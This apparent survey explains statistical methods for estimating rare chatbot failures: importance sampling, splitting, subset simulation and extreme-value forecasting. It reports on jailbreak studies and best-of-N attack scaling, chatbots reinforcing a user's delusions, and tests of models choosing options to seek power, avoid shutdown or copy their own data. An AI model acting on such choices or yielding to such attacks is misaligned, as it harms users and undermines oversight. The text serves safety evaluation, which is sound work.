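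But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. No search would find an input that produces a particular code, although the code's probability is easy to work out by treating the codes as random. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such searches also often fail for the rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's setting, which leaves an estimate of exactly zero.

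In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) shifted the inputs for larger models. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were concentrated in a few versions. In one problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures, tests those values more often, and weights the results to correct for the extra testing. Because they created the versions themselves, they knew the probability of each one, so they could also test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, without its token probabilities.

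The method needed up to 156 times fewer problems than direct sampling to get equally precise results. This reduction depends on how Kim and colleagues defined a failure. They asked each question several times and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong, which filters out occasional errors. The factor was 156 for Gemini with votes of 16 answers, but only 1.06 with votes of four answers on the same problem. A chatbot user gets one reply, not a majority vote, so a safety evaluator should expect a smaller reduction unless the failures depend strongly on what the user writes.

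Weighting user profiles by their real shares, as we did earlier, is a form of importance sampling. If a profile fits 0.07% of real conversations but makes up half of the test, its weight is 0.0007 / 0.5 = 0.0014. Kim and colleagues knew their input probabilities exactly, but a profile's real share is usually uncertain.

A developer replaying real conversations avoids that problem because it decides how often to pick each kind of conversation. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of past conversations as risky, and 90% of the new model's failures would occur in replays of those. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 replays would contain about one failure. A sample of 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations would contain about 45 failures from the flagged group, each with a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02.

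The test could still miss failures among the unflagged conversations. About 95% of such tests would find none there, and their estimate would typically be 0.9 in 10,000 instead of 1. But each unflagged conversation has a weight of only 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, so if one did fail, the estimate would rise to about 2.9 in 10,000, not to a thousand times the true rate.

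## Splitting: reaching a rare failure in stages

In splitting, the evaluator runs ordinary conversations, keeps those that have come closest to a failure, and continues many copies of each. Unlike importance sampling, which makes failures common by changing the target model or the mix of inputs, splitting leaves both unchanged. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

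To use splitting on the man with the headlights, the evaluator needs a risk score for unfinished conversations and a series of levels. Suppose that the failure is telling him to follow one of the cars. The levels might be that the chatbot treats the flashes as meaningful, that it agrees somebody is sending them, that it helps him decode them, and finally that it tells him to follow a car. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

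1. Run 1,000 conversations. Stop each one when it reaches level 1 or the turn limit, and save the transcripts that reached level 1.
2. Draw 1,000 copies at random from the saved transcripts. Continue each copy with fresh randomness, so that two copies of one transcript can go different ways, until it reaches level 2 or the turn limit.
3. Do the same for levels 3 and 4.

Since a conversation has to pass every level to fail, the failure probability is a product:

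P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2 | reached level 1) × … = ∏ pₖ

The evaluator estimates each pₖ as the share of runs that pass. If 100 of the 1,000 runs pass at each of the four stages, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This takes 4,000 runs. The same number of direct runs would produce 0.4 failures on average, and about two thirds of tests of that size would find none.

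López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, a study of wireless networks, gives an approximate error for splitting with M runs per stage, assuming that the stages are independent:

(relative standard error)² ≈ Σ (1 − pₖ) / (pₖ × M)

In the example this is 4 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.036, a relative error of about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 278,000 conversations to do as well. The table shows how the error depends on the number of stages when the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the total is always 4,000 runs:

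| Stages | Runs per stage | Share passing each stage | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct sampling) | 4,000 | 0.01% | 158% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1% | 31% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 8 | 500 | 32% | 19% |

Going from four stages to eight gains almost nothing. Using too few stages risks having no run pass a level, which would make the estimate zero.

Runs in later stages are also shorter than whole conversations, because each copy starts where its transcript left off. Suppose conversations last up to 20 turns and reach the four levels at turns 5, 10, 15 and 20. The 4,000 runs then take about 47,000 turns, compared with 80,000 for 4,000 complete conversations.

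An evaluator who doesn't know where to put the levels can use the runs' scores to set them. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes adaptive splitting, which typically keeps a fixed share of runs at each stage, choosing the most advanced. Subset simulation, a closely related method, makes new samples with a Markov chain, which repeatedly changes an existing sample at random and rejects any change that would put it below the current level.

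### What copying requires

López points out that splitting needs a simulator that can restart from an intermediate state with new random draws. Chat models suit this well because their next reply depends on the text they are given. An evaluator who has the transcript, the hidden instructions and the simulated user's profile can therefore copy the conversation exactly. Splitting doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so an outsider could use it on a closed model through any interface that accepts transcripts.

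A transcript isn't enough to restart a conversation partway through if the chatbot or the simulated user relies on hidden memory. It doesn't contain what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats, or a simulated user's private plan unless the software saves it. If the model can book flights or delete files, the evaluator also has to save the state of the booking system and the files.

The copies also need randomness so that they continue differently. At the least random setting, ten copies of a transcript might all continue in the same way and give the evaluator no more information than one would. The self-treatment study used this setting wherever it could.

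### Where the stages mislead

Splitting works poorly when a failure comes without warning. Suppose the chatbot tells the man to follow a car in 2 conversations in 10,000. Half of these failures follow the gradual build-up, and half happen suddenly in conversations that had not even reached level 1. The stages make the gradual failures common, but the sudden ones can appear only among the first 1,000 runs. About 90% of tests would include no sudden failure and give an estimate near 1 in 10,000. Most of the others would include one, which adds 1 in 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 11 in 10,000. As with importance sampling, the estimates are right only on average.

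The estimate also becomes less precise when copies of the same conversation stay alike. Even if everything works as intended, the 100 or so failures at the end of the example come from only about 40 of the first 1,000 conversations. The problem is worse if a saved transcript already determines whether its copies will pass the next level. Suppose that 10 of the 100 saved transcripts always pass and the other 90 never do. The 1,000 copies then provide only as much information as 100 conversations. If this happened at each of the last three stages, the relative error would be about 53% instead of 19%. Repeating the whole procedure several times from new conversations would reveal the extra variation, but would require several times as many conversations.

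Judging errors affect every level, but splitting makes them less serious in one respect. Failures make up 10% of the conversations in the last stage, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises the measured share only to about 11%. In a direct test, the same error rate would raise a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to a measured rate of about 1 in 100.

That helps only with mistakes that arise in the last stage. If the judge mistakes a detective story for a delusion early on, the conversation can pass level after level, and the evaluator ends up with many copies of the same mistake. People can read the 100 final failures, and if they confirm only 60, the estimate falls from 10 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. This wouldn't recover failures whose early signs the judge missed, because the evaluator would seldom have copied those conversations.

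### Choosing the risk score

A risk score has to rise before the failure happens. If the evaluator scored how upset the man sounds, most copies would be of conversations in which he is distressed and the chatbot is careful, and the cheerful conversations in which the chatbot plays along would rarely be copied. Scoring each reply separately could also fail, because few steps in a conversation like Allan Brooks's look alarming on their own.

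The ideal score is the probability that the conversation will eventually fail, given what has happened so far. Yang and colleagues explain that nobody can simply calculate this score, because before the first word it equals the failure probability the evaluator is trying to estimate. Training a model to predict it takes examples of failures, which the evaluator lacks. Some failures, such as an agent deleting important data, also have no obvious halfway point.

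Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a learned approximation for attacks, called RECAST, in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*. RECAST takes an unfinished conversation and estimates how many turns remain before the first unsafe reply. The researchers trained and tested it on 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. It predicted 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with false alarms in 12.3% of cases.

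In splitting, a false alarm wastes some copies, while a missed failure can make the estimate too low. A score that rises only two or three turns before a failure also leaves little room for four stages. Lin and colleagues studied people hiding a harmful aim across several messages, and the warning signs in those conversations may look nothing like those of a delusional spiral.

Another option is to score the model's internal activity. Parulekar and Liu did this with adaptive splitting on Wu and Hilton's problem of rare tokens, again using three very small models. Their method had less bias than the strongest earlier method on two of the models and nearly tied with it on the third. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it could still do better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. The choice between them depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse.

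### SCARCE

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, June 2026), a study of jailbreaks, comes closer to chatbot safety. It estimates the probability of an unsafe reply at each of five turns for a hypothetical population of users in which a stated fraction is hostile. A language model plays the hostile users, rewriting its request to get Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classifies the replies as safe or unsafe.

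Wang and colleagues compute the risk score from Llama Guard's internal activity as it processes a reply. They represent this activity as a list of numbers and score each reply by its position along the direction in which the replies vary most. They then run subset simulation with rising thresholds on that score. For hostile fractions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the 2.6% doesn't measure how close the estimates were to the true values.

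The failures were also rare only because the researchers assumed that few users were hostile. The attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, and the researchers multiplied this rate by the hostile fraction, treating failures with other users as negligible. With 1 hostile user in 1,000, a success rate of 20% becomes a failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Counting successful attacks and multiplying by the hostile fraction gives the same answer without stages, and the researchers calculated their reference values this way. They also used labelled replies to correct for failures that the score misses and harmless replies that it counts as failures. When they applied the same correction to another kind of attack, the error was about 42%. After they recalculated the correction, the error was 2.93%.

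The choice of score made an enormous difference. Each row below gives the result for the best threshold tried:

| Risk score | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| Direction in which replies vary most | 2.6% |
| Direction from the average harmless reply to the average harmful one | 2.8% |
| Direction that best separates labelled replies (Fisher's method) | 17% |
| Closeness to the cluster of harmful replies | 57% |
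| Logistic regression on labelled replies | 115% |
| Harmless-to-harmful direction, rotated by 90 degrees | 3,996% |

The rotated direction was the worst score here, but it had been the most accurate when the researchers estimated how often a program misreads handwritten digits, so a score's success in one domain is no reason to trust it in another. More sampling didn't correct the estimates from the score based on closeness to harmful replies, which stayed at about 0.7 times the reference values whether the researchers used 20,000 samples or 500,000.

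When hostile users are rare, tiny errors on harmless replies are enough to ruin an estimate. If 1 user in 1,000 is hostile, the estimate doubles when harmless replies cross the final threshold just a thousandth as often as hostile users' replies do. SCARCE's stages also work on replies that the researchers had already recorded, so it never continues a conversation from a copied transcript.

### RARETRAP

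*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) uses subset simulation without looking inside the target model. Its method, RARETRAP, measures two faults that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Neither fault harms the user in the sense used in earlier sections, but both have a score that rises gradually.

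RARETRAP turns 200 random numbers into a message of 40 tokens from a small model's vocabulary. It sends 1,000 such messages to the target model and keeps the 100 with the most severe replies. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those messages until it has another group of 1,000, accepting a change only if the new reply still passes the severity level set by the 100.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. At each of the first three levels, a tenth of the replies passed, and about a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 replies, and sampling that many directly would have found about one such reply.

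Eshra and colleagues report that RARETRAP took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations in the cases that needed stages. It took as few as 200 in cases where at least 10% of replies showed the fault, because direct sampling was enough. In four cases, they ran RARETRAP five times each, and the average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events, which they couldn't check this way.

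The messages differ from what users write. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial messages to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the small model that supplies the vocabulary also changes the population of messages, sometimes with large effects. One Nemotron model gave over-long replies to 54.5% of messages built from its own vocabulary and to 0.93% of those built from another model's. The probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same messages, but the researchers call them controlled reference measures, "not … estimates of deployment prevalence".

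Tied scores can also make RARETRAP's estimates too low. It counts exactly 10% of the samples as passing each intermediate level, so if ties put 30% at or above a level, the estimate for that stage is a third of what it should be. Reply lengths rarely tie, but a judge that scores conversations for harm from 1 to 10 would often produce ties. An evaluator could avoid the error by using the share of samples that actually pass.

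### Rare Event Analysis

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, February 2026) does without fixed levels by adapting a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. The method starts with one text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then chooses at random between the new version and the old one, favouring more extreme scores. It strengthens this preference over ten steps and finally uses importance weights to work back to the model's normal probabilities.

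The experiments used TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. For the main results, every story started from the same half-sentence about a rhinoceros in a forest. The experiments measured how often the model writes text that is very hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length, and how often it writes text to which it assigns an extremely high or low probability. With roughly 400 million tokens for each approach, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could.

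The samples also showed what the rare texts look like. Some of the least readable stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave these texts a high probability even though no children's story reads like that. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model resorts to repetition in unfamiliar contexts, and they propose watching for repeated tokens as an easily computed early warning.

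The estimates are rougher for the rarest texts. When the researchers doubled the number of cuts, some of these estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they are probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities and report that it never found those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. It is hard to reach a very different kind of failure by making small changes to one text.

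Any text can be scored for readability, but most safety failures either happen or don't. For such failures, Dorman and colleagues recommend building a smoother substitute score, so the evaluator again faces the difficulty of choosing one. The cutting step could easily be applied to a conversation, since an evaluator could cut it at any turn and have the simulated user and the target model write the rest again.

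### Searching and measuring

Saving a conversation and branching from it doesn't by itself produce a probability. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, software that does this for whole customer service conversations on τ-bench. DIVERT saves the transcript together with the state of the agent, its tools and the simulated customer. A language model picks a turn where a different message might change what follows, and another call writes three alternatives. DIVERT sends the one least like the original and continues from there.

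With a budget of 12 conversations per task, replacing four full runs with branches raised the number of failures found from 13.6 to 16.2 per 100,000 tokens. The number of tasks with at least one failure, averaged over three areas of customer service, rose from 78 to 81. This is a modest gain for a developer who wants to find faults.

DIVERT deliberately selects unusual messages, so the share of its conversations that fail is not a failure rate. Suppose it finds a message that the simulated customer would send once in 1,000 times at that point, and the agent fails half the time after receiving it. Half of the search's attempts with that message fail, but in ordinary use the message would lead to failure in only 1 in 2,000 of the conversations that reach that point. Failure-seeking simulators have the same limitation. Splitting also concentrates on dangerous conversations, but it copies them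 without changing how the user or the chatbot behaves afterwards, and it tracks how rare each stage was. It can therefore provide both examples of failures and an estimate of their probability.

No published study appears to have used splitting to estimate a failure probability over whole conversations with realistic simulated users. The necessary parts exist separately, since Nakash and colleagues can save and restart a conversation and RECAST scores unfinished ones. An obvious first trial would use a failure that occurs in about 1 conversation in 1,000. Direct sampling of 100,000 conversations would give about 100 failures, enough to check whether splitting gives the right probability.

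## Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Importance sampling and splitting have to produce failures before an evaluator can use them to measure how often failures happen. An evaluator can instead extrapolate, by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each test input and estimating how close it will come on the worst of a much larger number of inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed this method for single queries in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

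They start from each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. For n queries at deployment, Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- *worst-query risk*, the highest of the n elicitation probabilities
- *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold, such as 0.5
- *aggregate risk*, the probability of at least one failure if every query gets one reply, or 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

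If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query passes the 0.5 threshold, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, is 63%. Aggregate risk is the right measure when a single failure would be a catastrophe, such as working instructions for a weapon. It is less useful for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, because some failure is nearly certain. The expected number of failures is more informative in that case.

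### Extending a straight line

The forecast uses a transformed probability, the elicitation score, which is −ln(−ln p). It rises with p, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise be squashed together near zero. Write Q(n) for the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Since the share above Q(n) is 1/n,

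ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The paper prints the last line with ln n − b, which is a sign error, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct form. Undoing the transformation gives a power law, in which −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold:

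−ln p = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a)

Suppose the worst elicitation probability is 0.0001 in 100 queries and 0.001 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast keeps multiplying by 0.75:

| Number of queries | −ln p | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
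| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

In this example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. The misprinted formula would give 98% instead of 0.6% for the worst probability in 10,000 queries.

The same line gives the other two quantities. About 1 query in 6.6 million would have an elicitation probability of 10%. If the line holds for the whole top 1% of queries, those queries would produce about 0.5 failures in a deployment of 100,000, or a 40% chance of at least one. The worst single query in that deployment would produce a failure only 2% of the time.

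Small measurement errors grow quickly in the forecast. If the worst probability in 1,000 queries were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6%, and if it were 0.0005, the forecast would be 0.6%.

### Why ten queries

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest test scores, not just to two points. Their reason for leaving out the rest comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that the highest values from most well-known distributions follow one of three patterns. The tail can be heavy, it can be light, or it can stop at a finite maximum. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores have the light kind, named after Emil Gumbel, which produces the straight line. They justify this by analogy with training,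 where a model's error falls predictably with more computation, so the assumption rests on how well the forecasts work.

The theory applies only far out in the tail. Including hundreds of ordinary queries would bias the line towards typical behaviour, while using only two or three would make it depend heavily on chance. Engelke and colleagues describe choosing how many to use as a trade-off between bias and variance. The theory gives no specific reason to use ten. Ten queries are the top 1% of a 1,000-query test but the top 10% of a 100-query test, which may include fairly ordinary queries.

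### How well the forecasts did

For their main test, Jones and colleagues picked 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them on 100 to 1,000 queries, then used the results to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

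They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which describes all the scores in the test with a bell curve and reads the extremes off that curve. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous subjects | 1.7 | 2.4 |
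| Behaviour frequency, dangerous subjects | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous subjects | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better throughout, but its average error of 1.7 is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The line's error fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal fit barely improved, because more ordinary queries add little information about the extremes.

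The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal fit 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues take 50% as the mark of an unbiased method. But the worst of n queries is random, and about 63% of the time it exceeds Q(n), the level that one query in n exceeds. A forecast that got Q(n) exactly right would therefore underestimate the worst-query risk about 63% of the time. Compared with 63% rather than 50%, the line was even more biased towards overestimating risk.

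Most of these results rely on proxies. Sampling enough replies to measure tiny probabilities would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword within that sentence. Each calculation takes a single pass through the model. The sentence measure misses replies that give the same information in other words, and the keyword measure assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's reply.

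In a smaller check, they sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when they assumed the worst probability would stay the same as in the test. This is the most encouraging result for conversations, where no single sentence defines a failure. But these failures were common enough to appear in a few hundred replies, and a keyword can appear in a reply that gives no useful help.

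For misaligned choices, the researchers used two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own data elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick the misaligned option. In tests where no prompt had made that option more likely than not, the error in worst-query risk rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When they combined the answers to ten random questions, the two methods did about equally well. Choosing between two written options may also be a poor guide to what a model would do when it can act freely.

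### Repeated attempts and power laws

A larger deployment contains more distinct queries and gives people more attempts at the same request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a request still hasn't worked after k independent attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. But earlier experiments on mathematics problems and jailbreaks found that this chance, averaged over many requests, follows a power law, which falls much more slowly.

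Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the power law to a heavy tail of requests with very small success probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of requests that still hold out is then

∫ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1), for p from 0 to 1

After 100 attempts, about 1% of requests have still not worked, although a request with p = 0.5 would almost certainly have worked within ten. The easy requests work early, so the later decline depends on the hard ones. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the share of requests that have not worked after k attempts falls as k^(−b) if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only then. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link. This link also explains why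 Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreak data. Every request eventually worked on that model, so its distribution of success probabilities had no such tail near zero, and the share of requests that had not worked fell faster than a power law.

This power law depends on the requests least likely to cause a failure, and Jones and colleagues' forecast depends on those most likely to, so neither can replace the other. While failures are rare, k attempts are about k times as likely to produce one as a single attempt is. The power law appears only after most requests have caused a failure.

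Fitting a straight line to the early attempts can therefore give badly wrong forecasts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that the early pattern may not last, and that the points on the line aren't independent because they all come from the same samples. They instead estimate how the success probabilities vary, using a flexible curve called a beta distribution, and make more attempts at the hardest requests.

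Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same curve to forecast jailbreaks. If a share H of requests has not produced a jailbreak after n attempts, they estimate the share after N attempts as H × (n/N)^α, where α comes from the fitted curve. With α = 0.3, for example, 40% after 100 attempts becomes 20% after 1,000. Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival on the first attempt but better within 15 attempts.

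### Where the forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum tested Jones and colleagues' forecast and split its error into parts. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high when the tail is straight. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test happens to miss a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. The line then describes only the other kinds, so the forecast is too low.

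They tried the forecast on real messages that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test messages, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the actual worst probability was typically 5 (Gemma 3 1B) to 246 (Gemma 3 27B) times the forecast. This is a harsh test because 44 messages is less than half the size of the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm.

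More data doesn't reliably fix the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar measure on a broader set of messages to compare tests of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 messages, using each test to forecast a deployment ten times as large. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 messages and too high with the larger tests. Evaluators therefore can't assume an error they measured at one scale will have the same sign at the next.

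Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. Their first attempts on the toxic messages ruined the models, which then answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered normally. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

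No later method appears to have replaced the original forecast. Angell and colleagues improved its inputs, replacing the fixed sentences with importance-sampling estimates of harm and using extreme values to predict risk on unseen queries. Parulekar and Liu suggest that their estimates could also be used as inputs to the forecast. RARETRAP, from Eshra and colleagues, avoids extrapolation by sampling the tail in stages. OpenAI's replays also avoid extrapolation, but can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

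### From queries to conversations

To use the forecast for conversations, an evaluator would replace the query with a user profile and an opening message. The elicitation probability becomes the probability that a conversation starting from that pair fails:

p(z, u₁) = P(conversation fails | profile z, opening u₁)

For the man with the headlights, z is the description of him and u₁ is his question about why headlights flash twice. The evaluator would run each pair (z, u₁) many times, sampling new responses from both the simulated user and the target model, and count the failures. The rest of the method stays the same.

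Forecasting takes much more computation for multi-turn conversations, because no single pass through the model gives the probability that a conversation will fail. With 1,000 pairs, 100 runs of each and 20 turns per run, the target model and the simulated user each have to write 2 million messages. Even then, a pair with a failure probability of 0.1% would have about a 90% chance of producing no failures in its 100 runs. A pair with no observed failures has no usable score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

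Measuring a probability of 0.1% to within about 30% takes around 10,000 runs, or 10 million conversations for 1,000 pairs. The evaluator could instead run 10 million different pairs once each and measure the average failure rate directly. The forecast is therefore worth making only if failures are fairly common for the worst pairs, or if importance sampling or splitting can estimate each probability with far fewer runs. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to reach the top ten, which would also reduce the number of runs.

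Picking the ten highest estimates also favors pairs that failed more often by chance. Suppose that all 1,000 pairs fail 1% of the time. With 100 runs per pair, the top ten would each show four to six failures by chance alone, an apparent failure rate of 4% to 6%. A line through those values would forecast even worse pairs at deployment, although none exist. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the pairs and a new set to measure them.

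Existing tests also have too few profiles. SIM-VAIL has 30 combinations of vulnerability and intent, so its ten worst would be a third of the test, which is too large a share to be a tail. Transluce's 157 users are better, but extrapolating from 157 to 100 million conversations spans almost six orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues checked at most three. Writing 100 openings for each of ten profiles would give 1,000 pairs, but the ten highest might all belong to one profile. The line fitted to them would then describe different ways for one person to start a conversation.

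Users can also change after the test. Schwarzer and Niekum show that two populations can be almost identical on average and still differ by any amount in the tail, so a close match in ordinary conversations doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Their analysis suggests a way to add a margin. If the evaluator can argue that high-risk pairs are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, at every level of risk in the tail, they can calculate the forecast as if there were ten times as many conversations. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 conversations from 2% to 5%.

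Adaptive behaviour matters less within a conversation than between conversations. If the simulated user changes tactics after a refusal, the elicitation probability already includes the effect. But a real user may return the next day with wording that worked before, or share it with others, and a chatbot with memory may carry an earlier delusion into a new chat. Later conversations then have different failure probabilities from the first. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such cases from their forecasts, which assume that every attempt is an independent draw with the same probability.

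The hardest failures to allow for are of a kind that the test never produced. Suppose that 1 pair in 5,000 involves a belief the evaluator didn't think of, and that the target model fails in 30% of those conversations. Even if the evaluator drew the 1,000 test pairs at random from real use, there would be an 82% chance that none involved that belief. In that case, if the other pairs followed the earlier example, the highest failure probability forecast among 100,000 conversations would still be 2%. But the deployment would contain about 20 conversations with a 30% chance of failure, and about six of them would fail.
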